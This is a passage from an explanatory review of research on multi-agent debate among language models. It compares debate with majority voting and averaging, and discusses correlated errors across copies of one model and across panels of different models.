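The same holds in every later round. This makes the process a martingale, meaning its value can rise or fall, but the expected next value always equals the current one.

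For example, suppose five models each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p is 60%. After one round, p rises to 80% if all five answered correctly and falls to 40% if only one did, but its average over all outcomes stays at 60%. A majority vote would be right 68% of the time on the first answers and 67% of the time after one round of debate. Debate makes the vote slightly worse because the same first-round answers influence all the models, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

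The result depends on the assumption that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. In Dalkey's terms, the theory includes a pull towards the group but no pull towards the truth. The theory can't prove that a model never recognises a good argument, so experiments are needed to test whether models do.

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The table shows average accuracy.

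| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best for both models. For Qwen, the gap after two rounds comes entirely from the arithmetic task. On the other six tasks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. The accuracy of individual copies mostly stayed level, as the theory predicts, but on formal logic the average Qwen copy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. In another test, with three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

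Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards correct answers. In one version, a model that gave the right answer kept it from then on. This raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds, but the method requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead. In one, models kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

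*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the theory by weighting answers according to the models' confidence. If the models are more confident when they are right, their expected belief in the right answer rises each round. In the example above, if each right answer counted for 1.5 votes and each wrong one for 1, the average p would rise from 60% to about 65% in one round. If the models were more confident when they were wrong, the same weighting would lower the average p.

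### Copies of one model

Voting improves accuracy only when the right answer is the one the models are most likely to give. If five copies of a model each have a 40% chance of being right and otherwise give the same wrong answer, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often.

Personas do little to solve this. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five experts in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. If a model that tends to score longer letters higher plays all five recruiters judging the museum letter, their median score will probably also be higher for longer letters.

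Debate can make the copies' mistakes more alike. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating copies of a model with copies that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. Across three small models, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Debate improved on a vote by about one point for two of the models and by less for the third, where the gain could be due to chance.

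When a model was about to change its answer, Batra and colleagues also made it answer before it had written any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the one it gave after reasoning in 65.4% of changes after debate and 22.3% of changes without debate. Much of the reasoning written after debate may therefore justify a choice the model has already made. After twelve rounds, the three debaters were equivalent to little more than one independent voter.

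Copies of a model that debate each other sometimes do better than a single model, but the reason can be unclear. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three copies on six sets of fact-checking problems. The panel did reliably better than a single model on two sets and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other three. The single model was a different variant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate. Ji argues that copies with the same evidence can become stricter or more lenient in their verdicts without learning anything new, which may help on some problems and hurt on others.

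### Panels of different models

Using different models should help to the extent that they make different mistakes. For n equally accurate panellists whose errors have an average correlation of r, the mean of their estimates is as precise as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent panellists. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of additional models would bring the total above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

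The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But models share mistakes on questions with fixed answers too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer or are both accurate. Panels of more accurate models may therefore be less varied.

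*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) separates averaging from revision most clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite estimated the number of disks in photographs of 14 jars, discussed their estimates in groups of three until they agreed, and then answered again privately. The errors below are average squared errors on a logarithmic scale, with the equivalent factor by which an estimate would be too high or too low.

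| Estimate | Squared error | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| One model, before discussion | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of the three first estimates | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Group's agreed estimate | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model, after discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

Averaging and discussion each produced about half of the improvement from 0.230 to 0.164. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Mixed groups also improved on their averages when rating research papers and forecasting World Cup results. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of three copies of the same model on jars and papers, and found no significant gain from discussion.

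They conclude that discussion added information. But the agreed estimate would also improve if the weaker models conceded more than the best one, much as Dalkey's less accurate students moved towards the better-informed ones. This would explain why copies gained nothing, since no copy is better than the others. The average of several independent answers from the best model was more accurate than the mixed groups' estimates on all three tasks. The best model was Gemini for the jars and the World Cup but Claude for the papers, so an organiser could not have known in advance which one to trust.

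Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used a procedure closer to Delphi. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made private forecasts on 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revised once. When all three had the same background information, their median forecast became slightly more accurate, as the typical probability it gave to the true outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. The gain was similar when each model had different information, but it was not statistically significant. Panels of copies of a single model became slightly less accurate in both conditions, though chance could explain this.

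Other experiments favour voting over debate even among different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models on maths, general knowledge and common-sense questions. A majority vote among nine independent answers was slightly more accurate than three rounds of debate among three models, and it beat the best single model. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed panels scored between the best and worst panels made up of copies of one model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that mixed teams did worse than their members' best single-model team in six of eight comparisons, and conformed about as much as single-model teams. Llama and Ministral were an exception on hard maths problems, reaching 62.0% together, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% in teams of their own copies.

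Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A vote on a multiple-choice question can discard a minority's mistakes completely, but an average of estimates retains part of every error, so discussion has more to correct.

Creative work has no right answer to vote for. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), compared with voting, debate between different models raised the rubric score of their writing from 79.2 to 85.6 but made the results of separate sessions more alike. Applicants to the museum could easily miss a similar loss of variety, because each sees only one letter, while the recruiter reads them all.
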